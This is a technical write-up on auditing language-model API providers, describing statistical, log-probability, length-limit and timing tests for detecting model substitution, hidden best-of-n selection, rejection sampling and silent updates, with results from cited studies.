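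Gao and colleagues used a composite null with two members in their commercial audit. They compared each endpoint with the full-precision weights and with a 16-bit version, and flagged it only if it differed from both. *API-TAIL* uses a composite null with 16 to 19 members, depending on the model and request type, covering several temperatures and truncation rules, a default system prompt, various penalties and lower-precision weights.

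API-TAIL first runs each answer through a local copy of the claimed model to get the surprisal of each token, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. It then subtracts from each token's surprisal the expected value under the model at that point, adds up the differences, and divides by the standard deviation of that sum. The result, z, is near zero for a typical answer. In the Australian example, the expected surprisal is 0.61 and the standard deviation is 0.81, so as one-word answers Canberra scores −0.5, Sydney 1.6 and Melbourne 2.9.

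The auditor doesn't know the provider's real settings, so the next step is to find the effective temperature, the single value between 0.30 and 1.80 that brings the average z score of the whole batch closest to zero. If the provider sampled at 0.7 and the auditor had assumed 1.0, all the answers would look too predictable before this correction.

Finally, the test counts the answers whose z is still above 3. An honest service's settings tend to shift a whole batch together, and the fitted temperature removes most of that shift. A substitute model leaves individual answers that are atypical of the claimed model at any temperature. For each configuration in the set, the auditor simulates audits of an honest service locally and finds the count that 95% of them stay within. The threshold is the largest of these counts. For 200 answers, the thresholds were between 5 and 8.

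Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that they classed as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B-it. They sent short requests, with a temperature of 0.5 and at most 30 tokens, and ordinary requests, with the provider's default settings and up to 400 tokens. The table shows the results for 200 requests when a provider secretly answered 10% of them with a closely related model.

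| Claimed model and request type | Highest false-alarm rate at any honest endpoint | Power against 10% substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short | 0.035 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, ordinary | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| Gemma, short | 0.003 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, ordinary | 0.069 | 1.00 |

Doubling the requests to 400 raised the weakest result from 0.33 to 0.62. The service charged less than 16 cents for each 200-request audit, and the scoring took a few minutes on one graphics processor. With ordinary requests, the audit clearly failed to detect one substitute, the previous Qwen release served from the developer's own platform. Its power in that case never exceeded 0.07, even with a quarter of the answers replaced.

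Model Equality Testing and the Rank-based Uniformity Test had zero power against 10% substitution on the short requests when their thresholds were calibrated on the same set of honest configurations. Mei and colleagues adapted both rival tests themselves and gave Model Equality Testing only two answers per prompt from each side. But its power was also zero in a separate check on Qwen with ten answers per prompt and a somewhat smaller set of configurations, even when a quarter of the answers were replaced.

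The likely reason is that both older tests are very sensitive to temperature, so a threshold high enough to accept every legitimate temperature also misses a small amount of substitution. Zhu and colleagues consider this sensitivity a strength, since a provider that lets users set the temperature should use the one they choose, while Mei and colleagues consider it a source of false alarms. Which view applies depends on what the service has promised, so an auditor has to establish that before choosing the set of legitimate temperatures.

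The audit result can depend on which settings the comparison set includes. The developer's own Qwen endpoint appears to penalize repeated words. API-TAIL flagged that endpoint in 27% of simulated audits when the set left out such penalties, and in 3.5% when it included them. An endpoint that openly added its own system prompt still failed 79% of audits on short requests and 99% on ordinary ones, even though the set included a default system prompt.

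An endpoint counted as "honest" if it advertised standard precision or stated none, documented no added system prompt, and obeyed the temperature setting. Nobody checked whether any of the 26 endpoints generated extra drafts.

### What would happen if the service picked the best of several drafts?

This literature skips best-of-n because it focuses on providers that cheat to save money, and drawing four drafts costs more than drawing one. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) excludes changes to temperature and decoding from its audit on the grounds that they bring a gateway no extra profit when customers pay by the token. *DiFR* (2025), which verifies a service by replaying its sampling with shared random numbers, covers only ordinary sampling from a single model. Miao and colleagues mention hidden wrappers and altered responses as possible causes of a mismatch, but their detection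 experiments use substituted models.

So there is no validated test for reranking to report. What follows is inference from how the three statistics work.

Model Equality Testing would detect selection that changed which words appear at which positions. If the scorer favored lists, for example, more answers would open with a list marker. But Gao and colleagues prove that the test's Hamming kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, not on which tokens appear together. Suppose a model answers a two-part question with yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no equally often, and the scorer prefers answers whose parts agree. Best-of-4 selection raises the share of matching answers from 50% to 94%, but "yes" still appears half the time in each position, so the distance the test estimates is exactly zero.

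The Rank-based Uniformity Test would work very well if the hidden scorer ranked drafts by how predictable they were. Best-of-4 selection would then move the average percentile from 50 to 20. With other scorers, the test's power depends on how closely the scorer's ranking follows the log-rank score. The next table gives rough figures for 100 prompts and a 5% false-alarm rate, assuming that scores are normally distributed and that the auditor has matched the service's settings exactly.

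| Correlation between hidden score and log-rank score | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 17% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 52% | 93% |
| 0.4 | 59% | 98% | over 99% |

The top row may be the realistic one. Fein and colleagues measured how five reward models' scores correlated with how natural an answer was for each of ten language models, relative to the other nine. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some pairs of reward model and language model. These figures pool answers to different prompts, so they are only a rough guide. At a correlation of 0.1, detecting best-of-4 sampling with 80% power would take about 780 prompts.

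A more serious problem with API-TAIL is that its temperature fit may cancel out the shift that would reveal selection. Suppose the service always returns the most predictable of four drafts. The batch's average z would fall by about one standard deviation, but the test would then fit a lower temperature, which would bring the average back to zero. If the total surprisal of a typical answer has a standard deviation of 10 nats, the fitted temperature would drop by only about a tenth, from 0.50 to 0.45, which is well inside the range that the test accepts.

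The final count wouldn't expose a service that picks predictable drafts either. The test raises an alarm only when too many answers are unusually surprising, and such a service returns fewer of them. Picking the most surprising of four drafts probably wouldn't raise an alarm either. The fit would raise the temperature to compensate, and because the most surprising of four drafts varies less in surprise than a single draft, fewer answers would remain far above the new average.

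There is decent evidence that human scorers favor predictable answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the raters gave higher marks for helpfulness to the answer to which a base model gave a higher probability. They then worked out that when developers train a model on such ratings, its probabilities for answers of equal merit become the original ones raised to a power greater than one and rescaled, which they say "behaves like temperature scaling".

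Given Faria and Smith's exponential approximation, the same algebra should roughly apply to best-of-n. The match is imperfect because the power applies to whole answers, while temperature applies to one token at a time.

Models used as judges seem less consistent than people. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models through training and had each version choose the better of two short stories. One family slightly favored the more predictable story and the other the less predictable one, but most of these preferences were too small to distinguish from zero. A hidden scorer of this kind might barely change z, and API-TAIL would then pass the service because there would be almost nothing to detect.

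The test should work much better on a retry loop that sends failed requests to another model, because from outside that is partial substitution, which the test was designed to detect. A stock refusal that the claimed model would never have written could also score above 3 if it appeared often enough to exceed the threshold.

### Adapting the tests with a local simulation

An auditor looking for selection can keep the z scores and drop the automatic temperature correction, but this is safe only if the service has been shown to obey the temperature setting. Mei and colleagues found that scoring everything at a fixed temperature of 1 destroyed the test's power on three of their four panels, because the threshold had to cover every legitimate temperature. An auditor who has requested 0.5 and confirmed that the service responds to the setting has a better case for basing the threshold on 0.5 alone.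 The auditor can then use the average z as the test statistic and flag values that are unusually high or low.

It also helps to record the fitted temperature. On honest short requests to Qwen, where the true setting was 0.5, it averaged 0.498, so a fitted value of 0.45 would need explaining. The standard deviation of the z scores may help explain it. After the fit, it would stay near one if the provider simply sampled at a lower temperature, but would shrink to roughly 0.7 if the provider selected the most predictable of four drafts. It would hardly change if the provider selected drafts with a scorer that only weakly favors predictable answers.

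Whichever statistic the auditor picks, they can measure its power before sending the service a single request, by building a best-of-n service at home:

1. Generate a bank of answers to each prompt with the reference model, at the settings the audit will use. Keep these separate from the answers that will serve as the reference, because exact copies on both sides would distort the result.
2. Score every answer in the bank with several scorers that the provider might plausibly use.
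3. Simulate the service's replies for a range of n, and run the full test on them many times. The share of runs that the test flags is its power against that scorer and that n.
4. Run the same test on honest answers under every legitimate configuration, and set the threshold from the worst of them. Power figures calculated with a lower threshold don't count.
5. Fix the prompts, statistic, threshold and number of requests, and only then query the service.

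For the third step, the auditor doesn't need to generate n new drafts for every simulated reply. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) estimates what best-of-n would return by bootstrapping, which means drawing repeatedly from answers already in hand. There is also an exact shortcut. If a bank holds M answers with different scores, best-of-n returns the one ranked i from the bottom with probability

(i/M)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/M)ⁿ

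With a bank of 100 answers and n = 4, the top answer comes up 3.9% of the time, the 50th about 0.5%, and the worst almost never. The same bank therefore works for any n much smaller than its size. At n = 32, a bank of 100 would return the same top answer 28% of the time, whereas a real service would keep producing new ones. Answers can also tie, as they do under a pass/fail check. *BOND* (2024) proves a formula which implies that tied answers split their group's probability in proportion to how often the model writes each one, so separate draws in a bank get equal shares.

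The choice of scorers matters most because the auditor has to guess what the provider uses. The auditor can try public reward models, at least one of which should share a base model with the service. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models rank text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, so a provider that built its scorer from its own model may be selecting for that model's style. The auditor can also try log-probability per token, which OpenAI has openly used, and a safety classifier to approximate the check in a retry loop.

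For math and puzzles, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares three further ways to choose among 32 drafts: majority vote, the shortest chain of reasoning, and a trained verifier. On prompts from the number puzzle Countdown that had both right and wrong drafts, majority vote chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time and the verifier 3.1%. Two services could draw the same drafts from the same model and return noticeably different answers, so an audit tuned to one service's selection method might miss the other's.

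The auditor may well find that the test detects best-of-4 selection by log-probability nearly every time, but best-of-4 selection by a typical reward model only one time in six. A pass would then be strong evidence against selection by log-probability and almost no evidence against selection by a reward model. If the auditor is mainly concerned about reward-model selection, the test needs more prompts or a feature closer to the suspected scorer, and it is much better to learn this before the audit than after it.

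## Comparing the service with itself when no trusted copy exists

An auditor who suspects the developer's own endpoint for a closed model has no trusted copy to compare it with, but can still check whether the service is consistent with itself. Ordinary sampling follows a few rules regardless of the model's weights, and a service that chooses among finished answers will often break them.

### Prompts with a known spread of answers

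If a 20-sided die never lands on 17 in several hundred rolls, it probably has no 17. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to text generators. It looks for prompts that should make many answers about equally likely, such as a request for random capital letters. If only 10 of the 26 letters ever come up, the service has probably cut off the rest with top-k or top-p truncation.

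Top-k sampling keeps the same number of tokens every time, so repeated requests should produce k different first words on any prompt with enough possible answers. Ippolito and colleagues requested random nouns and random adverbs in batches of 100. They stopped when both prompts had produced the same number of different words and every word had appeared at least twice. If all the answers were equally likely, 2k log k requests would recover k with a probability of at least 1 − 1/k. For k = 40, that is about 295 requests.

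Tests of the method used 100 simulated systems for each of four models, with k between 1 and 500. Depending on the model, the method found the exact k 0% to 44% of the time and came within five of it 71% to 81% of the time.

Top-p keeps more tokens on some prompts than on others, so if the number of different tokens that appear varies by prompt, the service is probably using top-p. Estimating p is harder because the auditor needs the untruncated probabilities. Ippolito and colleagues used openings such as "She came to visit in the month of". If only nine months ever appear, the estimate of p is the combined probability of the nine most likely months. When they used GPT-2's probabilities, the estimate was within 0.05 of the true value for 93% of systems running GPT-2, but for only 23% of those running GPT-3.

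They also tested ChatGPT by asking it 115 times to roll a 20-sided die, and it returned only 14 of the 20 faces. With a fair die, any given face has only a 0.3% chance of never appearing in 115 rolls, so bad luck can't explain six missing faces. Estimates of p from four prompts ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 and averaged 0.81, but they couldn't check that figure against OpenAI's real setting.

In *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) recovered more of the settings, including the temperature. Their method needed the model's own probabilities for at least its two most likely tokens, which OpenAI's GPT-3 interface reported at the time. In tests on 100 simulated services with random combinations of settings, it identified the right combination every time. Estimating the temperature accurately took about 10,000 queries, and finding k took from 700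 queries for k = 30 to 8,000 for k = 100. Attacking each of the four versions of GPT-3 cost between $0.80 and $40. All of these tests were on systems that Naseh and colleagues had set up themselves, not on live products.

Both papers are now mostly of historical interest, because chat models no longer give a roughly even spread. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78% of the replies. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 52% of the time. Training models to follow instructions seems to make this worse. For the open model OLMo-2, the average distance from the requested distribution grew at each stage of that training, from 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap.

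Newer models do no better. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, sent 11 models 1,000 separate requests for each of 15 distributions, and ten of the models matched none of the distributions. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 chose almost evenly among the integers from −10 to 10 when prompted in English, but lost all randomness in Chinese. If a chat service today never rolls a 17, the most likely explanation is the model's own bias. The short-list test from Miao and colleagues uses these biases to tell models apart.

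Ippolito and colleagues listed several other innocent causes. If a service caches its answers or reuses random seeds, the same prompt will keep producing the same answer, as if the service did not sample. If it spreads requests across several servers that each run a different model and always return the most likely token, the results can look like top-k. The provider may also be testing different settings on different users, or change the settings partway through the audit.

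An auditor looking for output selection must also distinguish it from truncation, because both leave gaps in the answers. Truncation removes the least likely answers regardless of content, while a hidden check rejects answers because of their content. If every missing number were above 14, that would suggest a rule, but the model's own tendencies could produce the same pattern. The auditor needs a test in which those tendencies cancel out.

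### Changing the output limit

Most APIs let the user cap the length of an answer, and an auditor can use this cap to compare the service with itself. Nobody appears to have published this test, but it follows directly from how sampling works.

With an ordinary sampler, the length limit only determines when the output stops, so the first token should have the same distribution whether the auditor allows one token or 500. If the service selects among whole answers, though, the user sees the first token of the selected answer, and which answer is selected depends on everything that comes after that token.

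Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to drink a certain herbal tea every day, and half of the model's answers open with "Yes" and half with "No". The explanations after "No" are more cautious, and the hidden scorer always gives those answers a higher score. With best-of-2, the user gets a "Yes" only if both drafts open with "Yes", so the share of "No" rises from 50% to 75%. If the auditor then caps the output at one token, the drafts contain no explanation to score. If the scorer picks between the bare words at random, the share of "No" falls back to 50%.

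The auditor needs about 58 answers at each limit to detect this difference with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. The table gives rounded figures for other kinds of selection, all starting from an even split and assuming that selection does not affect one-token answers.

| Selection at full length | Share of "No" | Answers needed at each limit |
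|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4, scorer always prefers "No" | 94% | 16 |
| Best-of-2, scorer always prefers "No" | 75% | 58 |
| Best-of-2, "No" answers score one standard deviation higher on average | 63% | 230 |
| Best-of-2, "No" answers score half a standard deviation higher on average | 57% | 820 |
| Rejection sampling, check fails 40% of "Yes" answers and no "No" answers | 63% | 250 |

The auditor doesn't need to know the scorer, but does need a question where the opening word helps predict how the rest of the answer will score. If "Yes" and "No" answers score equally well on average and vary by the same amount, their shares stay at 50% however many drafts the service discards. The auditor should therefore try many questions on different subjects, using one-token requests to find those with evenly split openings. The auditor should then collect fresh answers for the test, sending short and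 long requests in random order so that a change in the service during the audit affects both equally.

Naseh and colleagues published a closely related test to distinguish greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, from beam search, which keeps several partial answers and returns the one with the highest overall probability. They asked for one more token each time and checked whether the earlier ones changed. Greedy decoding extended "Students opened their doors to the public" without changing it. Beam search produced the same words at first, but switched to "Students opened their doors for the first time" when allowed one more token. The test distinguished the two methods every time on 1,000 simulated services.

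Beam search would therefore also fail the length-limit test, although it discards only partial answers. A content filter that replaces finished answers with a refusal would fail too, because the refusal's opening words would appear only at full length.

The two conditions can differ for reasons other than selection. A service may tell the model its limit, for example by adding a line to the prompt, and a model told it has only one word may choose a different word. If hidden reasoning counts toward the limit, a tight limit leaves a visible answer only when the reasoning is short, and "Yes" may be more common after short reasoning. The auditor can avoid this only by turning reasoning off or by giving it a separate budget that stays the same in both conditions. A provider could also send short requests to different hardware or a smaller model.

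The test can also miss selection. A reward model can score the single word "No" as easily as a full paragraph, and if it prefers "No" in both cases, the share will be 75% at both limits. A match is therefore weaker evidence than a mismatch. Scorers that depend on the end of the answer, such as a check for a correct final result or valid code, should be the easiest to detect, as long as the opening word is related to whether the answer passes.

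### Checking reported probabilities against the answers

If the service reports log-probabilities, the auditor can compare them with how often each token appears. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities can approximate the frequencies that many identical queries would produce. But the approximation holds only if the service returns the answers it samples without choosing among them.

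In the Australian example, the reported probability of Canberra would be 0.80, but picking the shortest of four completions cuts Canberra's share of the answers to 52%. An auditor who used 0.80 as the expected frequency would need about 19 answers to detect that gap with 80% power.

The first token of the answer is the best one to use. Every draft starts from the same prompt, so the service should report the same first-token probabilities whichever draft it selects. Later probabilities depend on the earlier words in the selected draft, and selection affects those words.

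Before suspecting selection, the auditor has to allow for the temperature and truncation. Naseh and colleagues provide a convenient formula for the temperature. If the model gives two tokens probabilities p₁ and p₂, and they appear with frequencies f₁ and f₂, then

T = log(p₁/p₂) / log(f₁/f₂)

The formula still works if the service uses top-k or top-p, because truncation multiplies the probabilities of all the remaining tokens by the same factor, which cancels out in the ratio. Every pair of remaining tokens should therefore give the same temperature, apart from sampling noise.

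Selection will usually break that agreement. If the service returns the shorter of two drafts, Canberra appears 72% of the time, Sydney 27.75% and Melbourne 0.25%. The frequencies of Canberra and Sydney imply a temperature of 1.76, while those of Canberra and Melbourne imply 0.49, so no single temperature fits both pairs. But the auditor would need hundreds of answers to see Melbourne, and until then truncation could explain its absence. With only two tokens, some temperature always fits, so the auditor should choose prompts with at least three common first tokens.

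As with API-TAIL, selection by the model's own confidence can look like a lower temperature. If the service returns the more probable of two one-word drafts, Canberra appears 96.0% of the time, Sydney 3.75% and Melbourne 0.25%. Ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.5 gives 96.2%, 3.4% and 0.4%. Even someone who knew both distributions exactly would need about 7,000 answers, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 between them. The auditor's best safeguard is again to request a fixed temperature and confirm that the service applies it.

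The auditor also needs to know which probabilities the service reports. According to its *v1 guide*, vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, by default reports log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before any adjustment for temperature or penalties. A provider can choose to report the processed values instead. An auditor who assumed the wrong convention could mistake an ordinary temperature setting for selection. The simplest solution is to request a temperature of 1 with no truncation, penalties or token biases, which makes the raw and processed values the same if the service applies these settings.

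The reported log-probabilities also fluctuate. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks and found that each token's log-probability varied around an average. One reason is that servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. The auditor should therefore record the log-probabilities with every answer, convert them to probabilities, and compare their average with the observed frequency.

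When a service hides the model's reasoning, the probability of the first visible word depends on text that the auditor can't see. Under plain sampling, the average reported probability of a word still matches how often the word appears. But if the service favors drafts whose reasoning has already led to "No", the reported probability of "No" may be close to 1 in every draft it selects. Selection then raises the average and the frequency together, so the test loses most of its power.

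Many services don't allow the test, including OpenAI's when reasoning is on. Chauvin and colleagues sent test requests through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that answered, or 23%, returned log-probabilities.

If the auditor can run the test, and settings, caching and reused seeds don't explain the mismatch, the mismatch points to a step after sampling. This is much more specific evidence than a general difference in style. But the test doesn't show whether the service ranked several drafts, retried after a failed check or replaced the answer, and it relies on the provider reporting its probabilities honestly.

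### Comparing the service with its own past

An auditor can also record how a service behaves today and repeat the same requests later. This needs no reference model or theory about how the answers should look, but it can reveal only changes, so it will miss any selection that was already in place on the first day and has stayed the same.

Chauvin and colleagues designed Log Probability Tracking to make such checks cheap enough to run every hour. The auditor sends a one-letter prompt, asks for one token, and saves the log-probabilities the service returns for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. To compare two periods, the auditor averages each token's log-probability in each period, takes the absolute difference between the two averages, and averages those differences across tokens. Shuffling the requests between the periods shows how large a difference to expect by chance.

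One token is enough because retraining or compressing a model usually changes nearly all of its weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities even on an unrelated prompt. Chauvin and colleagues tested Log Probability Tracking on 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. They measured the chance that an altered model would score higher than an unaltered one, which would be 50% with random guessing. Log Probability Tracking reached 91.5%, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing. Checking GPT-4.1 every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with Log Probability Tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing.

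They then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might reasonably expect to stay the same. None of the 19 OpenAI endpoints showed a change.

Frequent testing needs a strict threshold. At the usual 5% level, an hourly test would raise about 438 false alarms a year on a single endpoint that never changed. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the problem as controlling false alarms while keeping the delay before detection short. Chauvin and colleagues compared each 24-hour window with the next, and counted a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. This rule will miss small changes, but the 37 changes they found with it are less likely to be false alarms.

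Log Probability Tracking cannot detect output selection on its own, because the model computes its first-token probabilities before the service has any drafts to choose from. If a provider left the model unchanged and began returning the best of four answers, these probabilities would not change. The method is therefore useful alongside counts of the actual answers. If the answers shift while the log-probabilities stay steady, the model and its prompt have probably not changed, and the auditor should look at the sampling settings and anything that happens after sampling.

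### Watching inputs where two answers nearly tie

Most services don't return log-probabilities, so Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues developed a second method, Border Input Tracking, that uses only the text (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). It relies on prompts for which the model's top two choices for the first token are almost exactly tied.

At low temperature, a near-tie between two tokens is extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. The model gives each token a raw score, and the odds between two tokens are e raised to the difference in their scores divided by the temperature. When the scores are equal, each token appears half the time at any temperature. If a small update to the model raises one score by 0.05, that token's share rises from 50% to 51% at a temperature of 1, which would take thousands of answers to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises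 to 99.3%.

When one token is clearly more likely than the others, a model sampled at low temperature outputs it every time, both before and after a small update. Chauvin and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the ratio of signal to sampling noise falls to zero for inputs with a single top token, but grows without limit for tied inputs under almost every possible small change to the weights.

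Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but computers store the scores with limited precision, and the scores fluctuate slightly between requests. This makes near-ties easy to find. Chauvin and colleagues sent each service many very short prompts, three times each at temperature 0, and kept those whose first output token varied, called border inputs. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints.

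The auditor then samples about five border inputs 50 times each to record a baseline, and later needs only three new answers to each. A single border input would be unreliable with so few answers, because an unchanged 50–50 tie gives three identical tokens a quarter of the time. In tests on altered open-weight models, this setup reached 90% on the first study's measure, and equivalent hourly checks of GPT-4.1 would cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing came closest among the other text-only methods, reaching 88% for $67.

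Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 live endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. On the cheap endpoints they selected, hourly checks would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

Border Input Tracking could in principle detect a new selection layer, because it samples the tokens that users actually receive. If a check began rejecting one of two tied answers, that answer would disappear. If the service began returning the better of two drafts, the preferred answer would rise from 50% to 75%, provided the drafts varied independently. The live study would probably have missed this smaller shift, because it counted a change only when a tie had nearly collapsed into a single answer. An auditor interested in selection should use a lower threshold and more than three new answers per prompt. Even then, one-word replies may give the scorer very little basis for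 choosing between drafts.

Both tracking methods depend on options that providers can withdraw. In September 2025, OpenAI started to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. The short condition in a length-limit test through OpenRouter would therefore need 16 tokens, which gives a hidden scorer part of an explanation to score. A user in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that gpt-5-nano accepts only a temperature of 1, which would rule out the low settings that border inputs need. On two endpoints that served gpt-oss models through Amazon Bedrock, the first token was not visible because the reasoning was hidden.

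Temperature 0 may also be a special case. Chauvin's summary of the two projects, *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, describes an unexplained jump in the number of requests needed to find a border input. The number settles toward one value as the temperature approaches 0, but many providers show a different value at exactly 0. Chauvin suspects hard-coded behavior but doesn't think it should cause such a jump. Until someone explains the jump, an auditor can't assume that a change at temperature 0 also affected users at ordinary settings.

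### From a date to a cause

With either method, an auditor can learn roughly when a service changed, but not what changed. The provider may have retrained or compressed the model, edited the system prompt, moved to new hardware or updated the software that runs the model. Miao and colleagues note that comparisons between endpoints have the same limit.

Some of these causes are accidents. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. That year, altered system prompts reached users of Grok on X three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. Any of these events could have triggered an alert, though none involved choosing among finished answers.

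Knowing when a change happened makes it easier to look for an explanation in public records. One of the eight changes that Border Input Tracking found matched an entry in Together AI's changelog. In January 2026, the company had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with about twice as many parameters. Customers who hadn't read the announcement could have believed they were still using the old model.

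Most changes don't come with such an entry. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that after an undisclosed change, the provider's compliance documents may no longer describe the system that customers use.

An auditor can run the length-limit and log-probability tests before anything seems wrong, save the results, and repeat both tests when the hourly check raises an alert. If the first word didn't depend on the output limit in March but does in June, and the service hasn't started using hidden reasoning or telling the model its limit, selection becomes a much better explanation than new weights or hardware, which would change the answers at both limits in the same way.

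## What response times and streaming reveal

Every draft that a service discards takes time to generate, even if the answer it returns shows no trace of that draft. Timing tests can therefore work without a reference model, log-probabilities or knowledge of the scorer. But many ordinary parts of a service also cause delays, and the provider controls when each piece of text leaves the server.

### Where the time goes

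A language model answers in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token. During decoding, it generates the remaining tokens one by one, because each depends on those before it. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) divide the user's total wait into the time to first token, which is mostly queueing and prefill, and the gaps between later tokens, which mostly reflect decoding speed.

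Each token takes roughly the same time to decode, so total response time should rise linearly with the length of the answer. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) found a correlation of at least 0.987 between the two for open models on their own machine. For GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, the correlation was only 0.370. They suspected that other users' requests, network congestion and speed optimizations weakened it.

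If a service streams each token as the model writes it, the time to first token depends on the length of the prompt and how busy the server is. It shouldn't depend on the length of the answer, because the model hasn't written it yet. If a service selects among whole answers, longer answers delay the first token, because the service can't send anything until the answers are complete and it has chosen one.

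### How selection changes the delay

Suppose prefill takes 0.5 seconds, the model writes 50 tokens a second, and scoring takes 0.2 seconds. With plain streaming, a 300-token answer starts after 0.5 seconds and finishes after 6.5. If a check has to read the whole answer first, nothing appears for 6.7 seconds. The first-token delay is then

prefill time + answer length × time per token + scoring time

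so each extra token in the answer adds 0.02 seconds to the wait for the first one.

In parallel best-of-n, the service generates all the drafts at once and waits for the longest. The same problem affects Copilot Arena, a platform that shows programmers two code completions side by side, where the slower completion determines the delay (*Copilot Arena*, 2025). If draft lengths follow a normal distribution with an average of 300 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, the longest of four drafts averages 403 tokens. The user then waits for 403 tokens to be generated, even if the service returns a draft of 250.

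Generating the drafts in parallel requires spare capacity. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, note that when a server can't decode all the drafts at once, some have to wait, and the delay approaches the sum of their decoding times. In rejection sampling, full generation times also add up, because the service starts a new draft only after the previous one fails.

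The table gives the average first-token delay in seconds for each design, assuming that the spread of draft lengths doubles along with the average and that each retry repeats the prefill.

| Service | 300-token answers | 600-token answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain streaming | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One draft, checked in full | 6.7 | 12.7 |
| Best-of-4, drafts in parallel | 8.8 | 16.8 |
| Best-of-4, drafts one after another | 24.7 | 48.7 |
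| Rejection sampling, 80% of drafts pass | 8.4 | 15.9 |

Parallel best-of-4 and rejection sampling have similar average delays, but the delays form a single cluster with parallel best-of-4 and several with rejection sampling. If 80% of rejection sampling attempts pass, 80% of requests take one attempt, 16% take two and 3.2% take three. For 300-token answers, the delays therefore cluster around 6.7, 13.4 and 20.1 seconds.

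Repeating one prompt can help distinguish best-of-n from a check on a single draft. With a single draft, each extra token in the answer adds the full 0.02 seconds to the delay. With parallel best-of-n, the returned draft's length affects the delay only when that draft is the longest. If lengths are normally distributed and the scorer ignores length, this happens on average once in n requests, and the slope of delay against returned length is exactly 1/n of the time per token. For n = 4, that is 0.005 seconds. A hundred answers to one prompt would be enough to estimate this slope to within about 0.0013 seconds per token, before allowing for server noise. Across prompts that call for answers of different lengths, the drafts all get longer or shorter together, and the slope is again roughly 0.02. The ratio of the two slopes gives a rough estimate of n, although a scorer that favors long or short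 answers would distort it.

Steering the model or secretly rewriting the prompt discards no drafts, so neither leaves this signature.

### Running the test

To see whether the first-token delay grows with the answer, the auditor needs prompts of equal length that call for answers of very different lengths, such as the nearly identical requests to count to 50 and to count to 500. Candidate answers to either request will differ so little that a scorer has almost nothing to choose between, but a layer that waits for the finished answer will still delay the first token. Each prompt should begin with a fresh random string of fixed length, because many services store their work on recent prompts and answer repeats faster.

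The auditor then sends the short and long requests in random order, with streaming on, and records when each piece of text arrives. A regression of first-token delay on answer length shows how much each extra token adds to the wait. If answers of 100 and 500 tokens differ by 8 seconds in first-token delay, and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 seconds, the usual sample-size formula requires only about four requests of each kind, whereas tests of the text can take hundreds. Auditors should still collect a few dozen timings of each kind, because delays don't follow a normal distribution.

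The auditor should repeat the requests with streaming off. A service that doesn't select among outputs takes about the same total time in both modes and draws its answers from the same distribution. But a provider could run selection only when streaming is off, since those users expect to wait for the whole answer. The unstreamed answers would then take longer, and their text might differ. The streamed answers can then serve as a reference sample, which is especially useful for closed models.

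A retry loop may discard drafts only on certain topics, so the auditor should also compare prompts on a suspected topic with neutral prompts that produce answers of similar length. For each answer, the auditor subtracts the time an answer of that length should take and plots the remainder. Requests that took one attempt will cluster near zero, while those that took two will cluster around the duration of a discarded draft. Prompts whose answers vary little in length make the clusters narrower and easier to see.

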